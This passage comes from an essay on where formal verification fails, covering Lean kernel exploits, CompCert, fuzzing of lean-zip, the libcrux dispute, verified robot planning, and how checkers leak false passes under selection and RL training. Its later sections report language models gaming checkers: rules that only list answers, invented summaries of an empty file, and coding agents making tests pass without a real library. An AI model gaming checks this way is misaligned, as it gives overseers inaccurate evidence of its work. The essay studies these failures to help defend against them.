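The postmortem still recommends a second kernel, because the disproof needed two distinct bugs, but it warns users to keep both up to date. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) gives the same advice. The comparator can run nanoda alongside Lean's kernel, but users have to switch this on, according to Reservoir, Lean's package index.

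A second kernel helps less if it copies the first. The lean4lean kernel had the same bug as the official one because its code for these data types was ported from the official kernel. In August 2026, developers fixed a different bug, in the test for whether an expression is a proposition. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof, but the developers believe that lean4lean did not have the bug.

A filter that required all three kernels to agree would probably have rejected a proof that exploited only one of these bugs. Nanoda would have caught the first, and lean4lean the second. This is a practical reason to use more than two kernels. Many are now available, and the Lean Kernel Arena compares kernels written in Rust, Haskell, C# and several other languages.

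The Lean Language Reference's August release notes, *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026), also describe a bug in how the kernel stores which expressions it has found to be equal. The result of one check could depend on which checks came before it. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the bug using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then built two different exploits, both of which Nanoda caught.

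Two other faults in the same notes were in software that the kernel depends on to work correctly. In Lean's runtime, a counter could overflow on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory and corrupt data that the kernel was using. Old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, give wrong results in rare cases. The counter fault didn't affect Nanoda because Nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime. But a second kernel adds little protection against a fault in a library that both kernels use.

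### When compiled code disagrees with the logic

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Genuine proofs are very long, but this one took a few lines. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the "proof" relied on a low-level function for extracting part of a string. For certain extreme inputs, the function's definition in Lean's logic returned an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string.

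Lean has a command, `native_decide`, that settles a statement by compiling and running code instead of doing the calculation in the kernel. It is fast, but it adds an axiom that the compiled result is right. The false proof evaluated the same expression both ways, got two different answers and derived a contradiction. The kernel worked correctly, but the user had introduced a false axiom by using `native_decide`.

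An axiom list shows this, and the comparator doesn't allow the command. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can therefore reject such proofs, but anyone who runs a verified program has to rely on the compiler. Lean's proofs are about the string function's definition, while the running program uses the compiled version. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days.

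A verified compiler is one way to close this gap. CompCert, which compiles C to assembly, has a machine-checked proof in Rocq (then called Coq) that the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the C program, provided that compilation succeeds and the C program has no undefined behaviour. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined what this proof assumes and where people had found bugs.

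The proof covers the middle of compilation, between the unverified code that prepares the source text and the unverified code that prints the assembly instructions. Most of the bugs were in the printing stage. One offshoot of CompCert printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result. Few programs need "nand", so the mistake went unnoticed until the developers compiled randomly generated programs. In CompCert itself, a faulty routine for copying memory produced wrong code on four processor families without any warning.

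Some errors were in the description of the processor. The same offshoot assumed that a certain kind of invalid memory access always returns zero. The real processor returns zero only when the address lies outside the memory it has made available. If the address is invalid for the program but inside an available page, the processor returns whatever is stored there. The compiler's proofs succeeded using the false description, so the coverage premise failed, with the processor as the environment.

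Several other descriptions omitted registers that an instruction overwrites. These errors seem to have been harmless because the compiler never kept anything important in those registers. A later optimisation could have started using them, and the compiler would then have produced wrong code even though every proof still went through.

Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs in CompCert's verified parts. They also note that the printing code lacked systematic tests, while researchers put much effort into removing the need to trust Rocq's translation of proofs into programs, where nobody had found a bug that affected CompCert. Rocq had averaged about one critical bug a year, but they thought it very unlikely that someone would accidentally trigger one and prove a false theorem without noticing. That judgment is reasonable for people trying to write a correct compiler, but the Collatz disproof shows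 why it doesn't apply to an author or a language model that benefits from finding a bug.

### Verified code beside unverified code

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) saw a similar pattern earlier in distributed systems, which spread one service over several computers. They reviewed and tested three formally verified systems and found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers or gave clients wrong results, but none were in the verified protocols. Most occurred where verified code interacted with the unverified code that handled networks and files, because the proofs relied on false assumptions about that code.

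In a more recent case, ten AI agents built lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved its central parts correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a blogger had a Claude agent attack the library for a weekend in April 2026. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that signs of verification wouldn't lead the agent to give up early. The agent used *fuzzers*, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs and check for crashes and misuse of memory. Sixteen fuzzers completed 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours.

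The verified code produced no memory faults, but the Lean 4 runtime had one in the function that reserves memory for arrays. For an extremely large request, the size calculation overflowed, so the runtime reserved a tiny block and the program could write past its end. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. The agent also found that a small file could crash the parser for ZIP archives if the stated size of its contents was enormous. No theorem covered the parser, which tried to reserve the stated amount of memory without comparing it with the size of the file.

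The round-trip theorem explains only part of the good result, because it covers only data that lean-zip has compressed itself, and an attacker can supply any file. The absence of memory faults on such files is due more to the Lean language, which prevents programs from reading outside an array. For the round trip, the theorem rules out wrong output that causes no crash, which the fuzzing did not check for.

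### The dispute over libcrux

There is less agreement about libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code. One was a byte-order mistake that caused decryption failures in the Signal messaging app. Another could repeat a number under the same key, which is the flaw the Wi-Fi attack exploited. Two more violated the official standard for the ML-DSA digital signature scheme.

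The other four were in the specifications and proofs of the verified part. For the encryption scheme ML-KEM, Kobeissi found a wrong constant, a missing mathematical step and a false proof about converting data to bytes. For ML-DSA, a wrong specification of multiplication undermined the proofs of the versions that use special processor instructions.

The paper first appeared on 5 February 2026, and Cryspen responded a week later. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) acknowledged bugs in an unverified wrapper and in a rarely used fallback, which Bhargavan had personally introduced. The fallback never ran on the machines used for testing. But Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and that libcrux was a pre-release library, only partly verified. Cryspen began revising its documentation to state more exactly what the proofs cover.

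That response does not settle whether the four errors were real, because Kobeissi had rewritten and expanded the paper by June. Part of the disagreement may depend on what counts as verified code. A wrong constant in a specification need not mean that the program computes the wrong result. But a valid proof cannot show that a correct program matches a wrong specification on inputs where they differ, so either the program contains the same error or the proof has a gap. Official test results can show whether the program is right, as they did for Philipp's FrodoKEM code, but they can't repair the proof.

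Kobeissi's main complaint is that users can't tell where the verified part ends. The paper finds the same types of failure in a verified library from Amazon. It also finds that the two projects differ considerably in how clearly they document the limits of their proofs and in whether they rerun the proofs automatically. Bhargavan agrees that precision matters and gives another example. Cryptographers write code whose running time doesn't depend on secret data, because an attacker could otherwise infer the secret by measuring the time. A compiler can undo this while optimising, and libcrux has no proof that the compiled program keeps the property.

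### Faults by layer

The table sorts examples by layer and gives a check that can reveal each fault.

| Layer | Fault | Check that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Interface to Lean | Proof steps accepted without the kernel (Kripner and colleagues) | Run the finished proof through Lean |
| Front end | Unfinished proofs reported without an error (Ammanamanchi and colleagues) | List the axioms |
| Kernel | Unchecked parameters of nested types (Lean Language Reference) | Run a current, independent kernel |
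| Compiler | String function that differs from its definition (Trail of Bits) | List the axioms of a proof; test a program |
| Compiler output | "Nand" printed as "and" (Monniaux and Boulmé) | Compile random programs |
| Runtime | Too little memory reserved for an array (kirancodes.me) | Fuzz the compiled program |
| Description of the processor | Invalid access assumed to return zero (Monniaux and Boulmé) | Compare with the real processor |
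| Neighbouring code | Bytes in the wrong order (Kobeissi) | Test on every supported platform |
| Specification | Wrong constant for ML-KEM (Kobeissi) | Compare with the official standard |

No row describes code that violates a specification it was validly proved to meet, because a valid proof rules that out. In practice, a proof leaves reviewers much less code to search for faults. HACL*, an older cryptographic library that Bhargavan helped to develop, consists of about 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified sources, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C, about 1% of the total. In nine years of use, its developers found errors in the specifications twice, and users found bugs in the unverified C more often than that.

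The table can't show how common each kind of fault is, because the faults people found depend on where they looked and which tools they used. Fuzzers are good at finding crashes, so they turn up memory faults more readily than wrong answers. Kobeissi's counts of nine and four don't show which side has more faults per line, because they don't account for the amount of code on each side. None of these studies tested processors for defects, so the lack of a hardware row isn't evidence that hardware is reliable.

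The three Lean release notes from July and August describe deliberate exploits of kernel bugs, and none mentions an honest theorem that turned out to be false. They are evidence of how hard it is to cheat Lean, but provide little evidence of how often an honest proof is wrong. The risk to a formal filter therefore depends partly on whether the process that writes the proofs tends to search for such bugs.

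The location of the faults also makes proof look more effective than it is. Developers tend to verify parts with a clear mathematical description, such as encryption or compression, and leave out network connections and file formats. The parts they leave out might well have more bugs than the others even if nobody had proved anything. A fairer comparison would apply the same tests to verified and unverified versions of the same component.

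In 2011, researchers tested several C compilers, including the partly verified CompCert, on random programs generated by a tool called Csmith. According to kirancodes.me, they found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. They did find bugs in the other compilers' optimisation passes.

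## From checked plans to sensors and robots

Even if the checker and compiler are correct, a robot may not carry out the plan that passed. In the 2023 driving experiments, the language model wrote a plan for a right turn in English and rewrote it in the checker's vocabulary, and an algorithm built an automaton from the result. On a real road, a camera system would have to supply the automaton's inputs, and a car would have to carry out its outputs. Each of these conversions depends on an assumption that the model checker can't test.

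| Conversion | Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| English steps to fixed vocabulary | The new wording keeps the meaning | "If it is safe" becomes a check for pedestrians only |
| Fixed vocabulary to automaton | The parser keeps the order and conditions of the steps | A condition ends up on the wrong step |
| Camera image to propositions | "Car from left" is true exactly when a car is coming from the left | A parked van hides the car |
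| Automaton's output to movement | Every action succeeds, and within one step | The car slides on ice |

If the car runs the automaton directly, mistakes in the rewriting and parsing don't affect the verdict, because the model checker examined that same automaton. The mistakes do matter if a person or another program follows the English steps instead. They also matter for training. Yang and colleagues train the language model on its English answers, so a mistake in the rewriting can lead them to reward an answer for a plan it doesn't describe.

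### Translating a request into symbols

*Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (Quartey, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) describes LIMP, a system that uses a language model to translate the instruction itself into a temporal-logic formula. A planner then constructs a route and a sequence of actions to satisfy the formula, so the plan needs no separate check, though the formula may still be wrong.

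One instruction asks the robot to bring a green plush toy to a whiteboard and to watch out for another robot in front of the toy. Slightly simplified, the language model's formula is

F(near toy ∧ F(pick up toy ∧ F(near whiteboard ∧ ¬near robot ∧ F(release toy))))

This formula requires distance from the other robot only when the toy arrives at the whiteboard, so a route that passes close to the other robot on the way also satisfies it. LIMP's planner is stricter because it treats the area around the other robot as an obstacle for the whole trip to the whiteboard, but another planner using the same formula might not. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a dissertation that develops LIMP further, gives a general avoidance formula that would fit this trip: ¬near robot U (near whiteboard ∧ ¬near robot), where U means "until".

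Quartey and colleagues tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments. For a set of 39 instructions that combined descriptions of where things are with constraints on order, LIMP's plans had the steps in the right order 92% of the time and satisfied every constraint 79% of the time. Two other methods, in which the language model chose the steps directly or wrote code, both scored 38%. LIMP's lowest score was 65%, on a set of 37 instructions with complex constraints on order. These figures are for plans, not completed runs, and nobody corrected the formulas.

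LIMP can describe the formula's steps to the user in English and revise the formula if the user objects. It can also display a 3D map of the objects it has located, but the user can't correct the object detector, whose misclassifications are the main source of error at this stage. Even with perfect detection, LIMP can misinterpret "left of the sofa" because it judges left and right from the origin of its map. Someone facing the sofa from the opposite side would mean the other end. The map is also fixed, so if somebody moves the toy after the robot has mapped the room, the plan satisfies the formula only on an outdated map.

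### Equal accuracy in simulation and on the road

Yang and colleagues argue that their driving controllers carry over from simulation to real cars. Their argument has three statements:

1. The controller's decisions depend only on visual observations.
2. If the vision system performs consistently in simulation and reality, for example with about the same detection accuracy, the controller behaves consistently in both.
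3. If so, and if the controller satisfies the critical specifications in simulation, it also satisfies them in reality.

Yang and colleagues ran an object detector called Grounded SAM on images from the Carla simulator and on NuImages, a collection of real driving images. They grouped the detections by the detector's confidence and compared how often it was right at each confidence level in the two sets. The results were similar, and they concluded that the controllers could move to real cars with the same degree of formal guarantee.

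Equal accuracy doesn't imply equal behaviour, because accuracy is an average over images and a controller reacts to a sequence. Suppose two detectors each process 1,000 frames with a pedestrian in view and get 990 right. Detector A's ten misses are scattered through the recording, while detector B's come in a row, just as the pedestrian crosses in front of the car. At ten frames a second and 10 metres a second, the car travels about a metre during each of A's misses, but 10 metres without detecting the pedestrian when it uses B. Both detectors are 99% accurate, and their accuracy at each confidence level could be identical too. If Grounded SAM behaved like A in Carla and like B on the road, the comparison would find no difference.

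The Carla runs also don't seem to have tested the detector. Yang and colleagues say the propositions came from the simulator, so the controllers presumably had perfect observations. Those results would hold on the road only if the detector were almost perfect there, not merely as accurate as it is on simulated images.

To be sound, the argument needs the stronger premise that, after any history of events, the detector's next report has the same probabilities in simulation and reality, and traffic responds to the car in the same way. Testing this requires recordings of continuous driving, because separate images can't show consecutive missed detections.

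### Including detection errors in the calculation

Another approach is to put the detector's errors into the system that the checker examines. The result is then the probability that a rule holds. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, start from a *confusion matrix*, a table of the probabilities C(y, x) that the detector reports y when the truth is x. Let O be the set of reports that make the controller move the car from state s to state s′. Then

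P(s → s′) = Σ C(y, x), summed over all y in O

With these probabilities, the car and its controller can be modeled as a *Markov chain*, a transition system with a probability on every transition. A probabilistic model checker can compute how likely the chain is to satisfy a temporal-logic formula.

In their example, a car approaches a roadside spot that contains a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop just before the spot if there is a pedestrian and must not stop there otherwise. When there is a pedestrian, the detector reports a pedestrian with probability 10/15, an object with probability 2/15 and nothing with probability 3/15.

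A car that starts at speed 10 and can slow by one unit per step has to slow down at ten steps in a row to stop in time. The controller slows down if the detector reports either a pedestrian or an object, but only a pedestrian report makes it come to a complete stop. The probability of stopping is therefore

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089

The paper prints 0.895, which is ten times too high. With this detector, the car would fail to stop about nine times out of ten.

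The multiplication treats every report as an independent draw. This overestimates safety when one correct report out of many is enough. For a detector with a 1% miss rate, it gives a probability of 10⁻²⁰ for missing ten particular frames in a row, yet detector B did so within 1,000 frames. Assuming independence underestimates safety when every report has to be correct. If the detector in the roadside example repeated its first report every time, the car would stop with probability 10/15, or 67%, instead of 9%.

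Badithela and colleagues also varied the detector's balance between missed pedestrians and false alarms. Higher recall, where the detector recognises a larger share of pedestrians, made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian. But it also came with more false alarms, which made the car more likely to stop where it must not, so no setting was best for both rules.

Error rates also vary with distance, and researchers have to estimate them from limited data. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, allow for both in a study of emergency braking. They divide the distance to an obstacle into bins and compute a confidence interval for the probability of detection in each. Because the probability also changes within a bin, they widen each interval by an amount taken from a curve fitted to all the data. A model checker then uses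 the least favourable values in the intervals to compute a lower bound on the probability of no collision.

The bound holds only if all the intervals are right, so each one needs a higher confidence level than the final result. For 95% confidence overall with 20 bins, each interval needs 99.75%. The guarantee also assumes the widening is large enough, which depends on how well the fitted curve describes the detector.

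Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on a simulated detector that recognised the obstacle with a probability of about 18% at 50 metres and 95% at 5 metres. The computed range contained the measured probability of safety for every bin width they tried. Without the widening, the range contained it only when the bins were very narrow. An earlier method that used single estimates instead of intervals had the same weakness, so it could pass a car that was less safe than required. The new method's estimates were also conservative with YOLO11, a neural object detector, in the Carla simulator.

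The calculation still treats misses as independent once the distance is known. Suppose one obstacle in 20 has a colour that the detector always misses, and the detector recognises all the others. Its miss rate is 5% at every distance. If misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row on the same obstacle would be about one in ten trillion, but it is actually one in 20. Adding colour to the states of the Markov chain would correct this, provided somebody knew that colour mattered.

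### Commands and their effects

The driving experiments assume that every action succeeds, so a checked plan can fail even with perfect perception. In the traffic rules, "stop" is true when the controller issues the command. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared takes two seconds and 10 metres to come to rest, but the trace contains "stop" throughout. Quartey similarly points out that a command to close a robot's gripper isn't evidence that the gripper holds anything.

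Rules can refer to measured effects instead, such as zero speed or an object in the gripper. The environment model can also allow each action to fail, but fewer plans will then pass.

*Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) measured planning and execution failures separately on a small robot arm that sorts and stacks blocks. A vision-language model proposes several plans, one neural network predicts the outcome of each, and another scores the predictions. As with a formal check, a plan that passes this learned one may still fail on the robot. In all 60 episodes, the chosen plan would have reached the goal if every movement had succeeded, but the robot failed in ten (16.7%) because of a bad grasp or placement.

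Without the check, 56 of 60 plans were already correct, but only 32 episodes succeeded. With the check, 50 succeeded. Removing four wrong plans can't account for 18 more successes, so most of the improvement must have come from fewer mistakes in carrying out the plans, either by chance or because the chosen plans were easier to execute.

The networks had trained only on simulated images, and real ones made the check less reliable. Given the camera image, the system ranked a correct plan first in 30 of 42 real scenes (71.4%). Eze and Crick then estimated the positions of the blocks and camera, and gave the networks a simulated image of each scene instead. This raised the result to 41 scenes (97.6%). The higher figure may be slightly too high, because the estimated positions also determined which plans counted as correct.

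### A verified safety module on a real robot

Verifying a large neural network is impractical with current tools, so Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, verify only a small part of the robot's control system. Their system, FEARL, uses two networks. The large one interprets the instruction, and in some versions an image, and produces a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The small one, with two layers of 32 units, combines that list with safety-sensor readings and chooses the action. For indoor navigation, the readings are 11 distances from a lidar (a laser scanner), and the actions are turning left, turning right and going forward.

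The indoor robot has five safety rules, one of which forbids moving forward when the three centre beams measure 20 centimetres or less. The small network has to obey each rule for every list of numbers that the large network could produce. If the large network misunderstands an instruction, the robot may go to the wrong place, but the safety rules still apply.

The verification is statistical. It divides the possible inputs into regions and certifies those where the small network appears to obey the rules. Outside the certified regions, a runtime monitor called a *shield* replaces unsafe actions. For the physical robot, the certified regions covered 77.1% of the possible inputs. The target was 97.6% confidence that the network breaks a rule on no more than 0.5% of the certified inputs.

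That 0.5% is a share of possible inputs, not of operating time. A robot that spends most of its time in a small part of the input space could encounter the faulty inputs much more often. The paper's bound on the violation rate grows in proportion to this concentration. If the robot encounters some inputs 100 times as often as it would if all inputs were equally likely, the bound is about 39%.

Corsi and colleagues tested FEARL on Stretch 2, a wheeled robot, in an indoor area of 2.5 by 1.8 metres. With the shield, the robot had no collisions in 18 episodes and reached its goal in 61.1% of them. Without the shield, it reached its goal equally often but collided in 27.8% of episodes, or five out of 18. If the shield made no difference, there would be only about a 2% chance that all five collisions fell in the unshielded episodes, so the shield very probably helped.

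The trial is weaker evidence of how safe the shielded robot is. If the robot collides with probability p in each episode, the probability of no collisions in 18 episodes is (1 − p)¹⁸. This falls to 5% at p ≈ 0.15, so the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is about 15%. The robot also failed to reach its goal in seven of the 18 episodes.

In simulation, two versions of the indoor robot broke the safety requirements in 1.3% and 2.7% of episodes without a shield. The physical robot used a different version with no overhead view of the room, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But its 27.8% collision rate suggests that a low violation rate in simulation is weak evidence that a physical robot will be safe. The shield also reduced one version's success rate in simulation from 80.1% to 68.2%.

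The rules apply to processed lidar readings, and the processing can hide an obstacle. When a beam has no valid return, the software records the maximum distance, 3 metres. A mirror that reflects the laser away from the sensor can therefore look like open space, and the robot can drive into it without breaking a rule. A more cautious design would treat the distance as unknown and allow only actions that are safe whatever the distance is.

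The software also averages the last three to five scans, which arrive at about ten a second. If someone steps in front of the robot, a five-scan average takes about half a second to reach the true distance. At its top simulated speed of 0.25 metres a second, the robot would cover 12.5 centimetres of its 20-centimetre safety margin in that time. The rule may also be too weak. Read literally, it applies only when all three centre beams measure a short distance, so a thin pole that only one beam hits wouldn't trigger it.

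One failure in the trial shows the benefit of separating the two networks. The tracking system reported the wrong position and the robot lost its way, but it kept avoiding obstacles. The safety module detected them with the lidar, so the tracking error didn't affect it.

### Improvement without a safety guarantee

In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) used temporal logic to improve a robot's training rather than restrict its actions. The controller was trained with reinforcement learning and involved no language model. They checked its recorded runs against the rules, changed the rewards to discourage violations, and trained it further. In simulation, the share of runs that satisfied a rule against long, sharp turns rose from 9% to 36%, and the share that reached the goal within the time limit rose from 18% to 54%.

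They then tested the controller on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, using the versions from before and after this training. The robot ran at half the simulated speed in an area a quarter the size of the simulated one. Both versions reached the goal. The retrained version took a smoother path, although it turned more often than it had in simulation.

The paper's abstract reports a 27% improvement in smooth navigation on the real robot, but this figure matches the difference between 9% and 36% in simulation. For the real robot, Sakano and colleagues show only hand-marked paths and give no success rate for the turning rule. The trial therefore suggests that the improvement carried over to the robot, but doesn't show how much. Even in simulation, 64% of the retrained controller's runs broke the rule.

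### What the successful trials share

All three robot trials took place in small spaces arranged by the researchers. FEARL provides the strongest evidence of a safety benefit, and its safety module needs only a few distance readings from a calibrated sensor. The block-sorting system also worked best when the researchers reduced the camera image to the positions of a few blocks. With so few inputs, engineers can compare each one with a physical measurement, which is much harder to do for everything a large network might infer from an image.

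The small interface also limits what a rule can express. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass cup too close to the edge of a table, a hazard that someone has to recognise from an image. For collisions, however, a distance rule can cover more than the driving rules do. The rule □(pedestrian in front → stop) works only if the detector recognises the pedestrian. A rule that keeps the car's stopping distance clear would also protect a cyclist, which the driving vocabulary has no proposition for, but it would make the car brake for a drifting plastic bag too.

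## How selection and training find the gaps

A faulty specification may do little harm when people write the code. Priya and colleagues found several specification errors in Amazon's C library, but no new bugs in the code. The programmers had written the code to do a job, so it worked even where the specification was too weak. Verification could miss a coding mistake only if the mistake happened to be in something the specification didn't cover, and nothing made that likely.

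A formal filter or reward makes it likely that some outputs will pass because of gaps in the specification. It favours any output that passes, whether or not it is correct, and it is applied to far more attempts than a person would make.

### What a filter delivers

Suppose that 20% of a language model's attempts at a task are right, 5% are wrong but pass the check, and the rest fail. Of every 25 outputs that the filter lets through, 20 are right:

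20 / (20 + 5) = 80%

That is much better than 20%, but more attempts can't improve it, because each new pass has the same one-in-five chance of being false. A weaker language model gains less from the same filter. If 2% of its attempts are right and another 5% pass wrongly, only 29% of those that pass are right.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on two sets of programming tasks. They filtered programs with the ordinary tests and used a larger, hidden set of tests to find false passes. Weaker language models produced more false passes, and some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When they penalized false passes, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free.

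They classify proof checkers as having no false passes. That is reasonable for a theorem if the checker is sound and the statement is the intended one. But a driving plan or a program can satisfy a weak specification and still do the wrong thing, and that is also a false pass.

Retrying does most damage on tasks that the language model can't solve. If 0.1% of its attempts pass wrongly, the chance of at least one false pass in n attempts is

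1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a checker independently passes one in 1,000 wrong outputs, the chance that it passes at least one on a task the language model can't solve is 1% for ten attempts and 63% for 1,000. For example, the model might face 100 tasks, of which it can't solve 50. On the other 50, half of its attempts are right, and the checker is assumed to reject all the wrong ones. With one attempt per task, about one in 500 passing outputs is wrong. If the model can try each task up to 1,000 times, stopping at the first pass, the same checker passes 50 right outputs and about 32 wrong ones, so 39% of the passing outputs are wrong.

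### Two kinds of output with the same reward

In training, correct outputs and incorrect ones that the checker accepts earn the same reward. Under the formula behind direct preference optimization, the optimal language model multiplies the probabilities of two equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so odds of 4 to 1 between them would not change.

Real training changes parameters that all tasks share, so a trick that works on many tasks is reinforced by each of them, while the right solution to one task may help little with the next. Whether training is more likely to find the trick or the right solutions then depends on which are easier to produce. Huang and colleagues noticed this when they trained language models to write specifications. An empty specification that verifies can score higher than a meaningful one that doesn't, so they gave empty specifications no reward.

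Suppose the wrong kind of output grows four times faster than the right kind in each round of training, and the share of right outputs stays at 20%.

| | Right | Wrong but accepted | Rejected | Right among passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 5% | 75% | 80% |
| After one round | 20% | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| After two rounds | 20% | 80% | 0% | 20% |

The odds go from 4:1 to 1:4, while the pass rate rises from 25% to 100%. Developers who watched only the pass rate would think the training had worked perfectly. The factor of four is invented, but the pattern is plausible. Tan's training runs reinforced programs that returned a constant because a weak contract allowed it.

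Group Relative Policy Optimization adds to the problem by rewarding rare passes most. In a group of eight, a single pass gets an advantage of about 2.6, while two passes get about 1.7 each. If the task is impossible, the single pass that gets this larger advantage is false.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about checkers that make random mistakes. Let p be the share of wrong outputs for a prompt. Their equation for its change during training is

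dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η sets the speed of learning, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J is the pass rate of right outputs minus the pass rate of wrong ones. If J is positive, wrong outputs die out, and the checker's mistakes only slow this down. If J is negative, they take over. Rad and colleagues trained a small language model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards, and the change from learning to unlearning came at J = 0, as they had predicted.

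In the table, J starts at 1 − 5/80, or 0.94, yet wrong outputs still come to dominate. The equation assumes that every wrong output has the same chance of passing, but a weak contract accepts the same wrong program every time. As that program spreads, the pass rate of wrong outputs rises from 6% to 25% and then 100%, and J falls to zero. A low error rate before training therefore does not reliably predict the rate afterwards.

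*Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls such errors systematic and points out that a language model can learn to trigger them, but not random ones. According to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), earlier researchers had corrupted rewards at random and seen little damage at rates up to 15%. In the controlled experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), some kinds of systematic error only delayed training, while others stalled it or made it collapse.

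Rad and colleagues also found that when several kinds of output earn the same reward, the one most common at the start crowds out the rest. On a single prompt, this would protect correct outputs if they start out four times as common as false passes. It would favour false passes on the hardest tasks, where correct outputs are rarest.

### Rules that only list the answers

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested for this with puzzles about trains. In each puzzle, the model gets a description of some trains and their cars, is told which trains go east and which go west, and has to find a general rule. If train0 has a red car and goes east while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a possible rule is that trains with a red car go east. The checker runs the rule and tests only whether it gives the right direction for every train, so the answer "train0 goes east"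 also passes.

To find such answers, the researchers renamed the trains and cars, kept their colours and other properties, and checked the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second. These are the results for the hardest 250 puzzles:

| Language model | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts | Shortcuts among passes |
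|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | under 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0% |

With the same checker and puzzles, the share of false passes ranged from none to nearly all across language models. A checker therefore has no fixed rate of false passes. Some shortcuts were also disguised as rules, but their formulas named particular cars.

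Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in language models trained without reinforcement learning on automatic checks, though they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. The open OLMo 3 models had this training and also used no shortcuts, but OLMo 3.1, which was trained this way for longer, used 13 in 1,000 puzzles.

The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original check as its reward and the other with the renamed check. In the first run, the scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the original score kept rising while the renamed one levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points, compared with a maximum reward of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

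The renaming check also has a gap. An answer that merely lists the eastbound trains, describing each by the exact colours and other properties of its cars, would still pass.

Similar behaviour appears outside logic puzzles. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four language models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, using eight settings in which an unintended action scores well. In one, the model had to summarise an empty file, and the scoring program checked only the format, so an invented summary earned full marks. The training raised the rate of such behaviour by 32% to 170%. Part of the rise may come from greater ability, because some of the earlier versions couldn't make enough progress on the harder tasks to cheat.

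A check can have this effect even when none of its tests are wrong. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library, and measured the result with 222 tests of a demo application. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents wrote real libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. With access, 11 of 12 runs passed at least 221. But in seven of those, the demo had its own copy of some features, and the library's version was unused or missing. No test checked whether the demo used the library. The agents weren't trained on the tests, but could run them while they worked.

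### Looking for gaps before training

Developers can attack a checker before they train on it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) generated many kinds of wrong outputs and recorded which ones each checker accepted. A loose arithmetic checker, which looked for the right number anywhere in an answer, accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28, and tightening the numerical tolerance then reduced it to zero. A loose checker for programs accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. It accepted 26 when printed text no longer counted as a result, and none after Ray added hidden tests.

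Ray then ran a simple learning procedure that chose among fixed answer templates. With the loose arithmetic checker, it received 97% of the possible reward while only 17% of its answers were right. With the strict checker, both figures were 91%. Ray planted the faults deliberately and trained no language model, so the experiment shows that such faults are easy to find, but not how common they are. The method also suits formal specifications. Cowbell Packing's contract required only `result >= 0`, so a program that always returns 7 would have satisfied it and revealed the weakness.

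Impossible tasks can test the checker. In a discussion among Lean users after DeepSeek-Prover-V2 produced invalid proofs, *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025) suggested adding false theorems to the training data. Any accepted proof of a false theorem exposes a fault in the checker, whereas an invalid proof of a true theorem looks like success. Rute replied that a language model may not try to prove something blatantly false. GasStationManager worried instead that if developers discard every language model that falls into this trap, they may end up with one that has learned to avoid traps.

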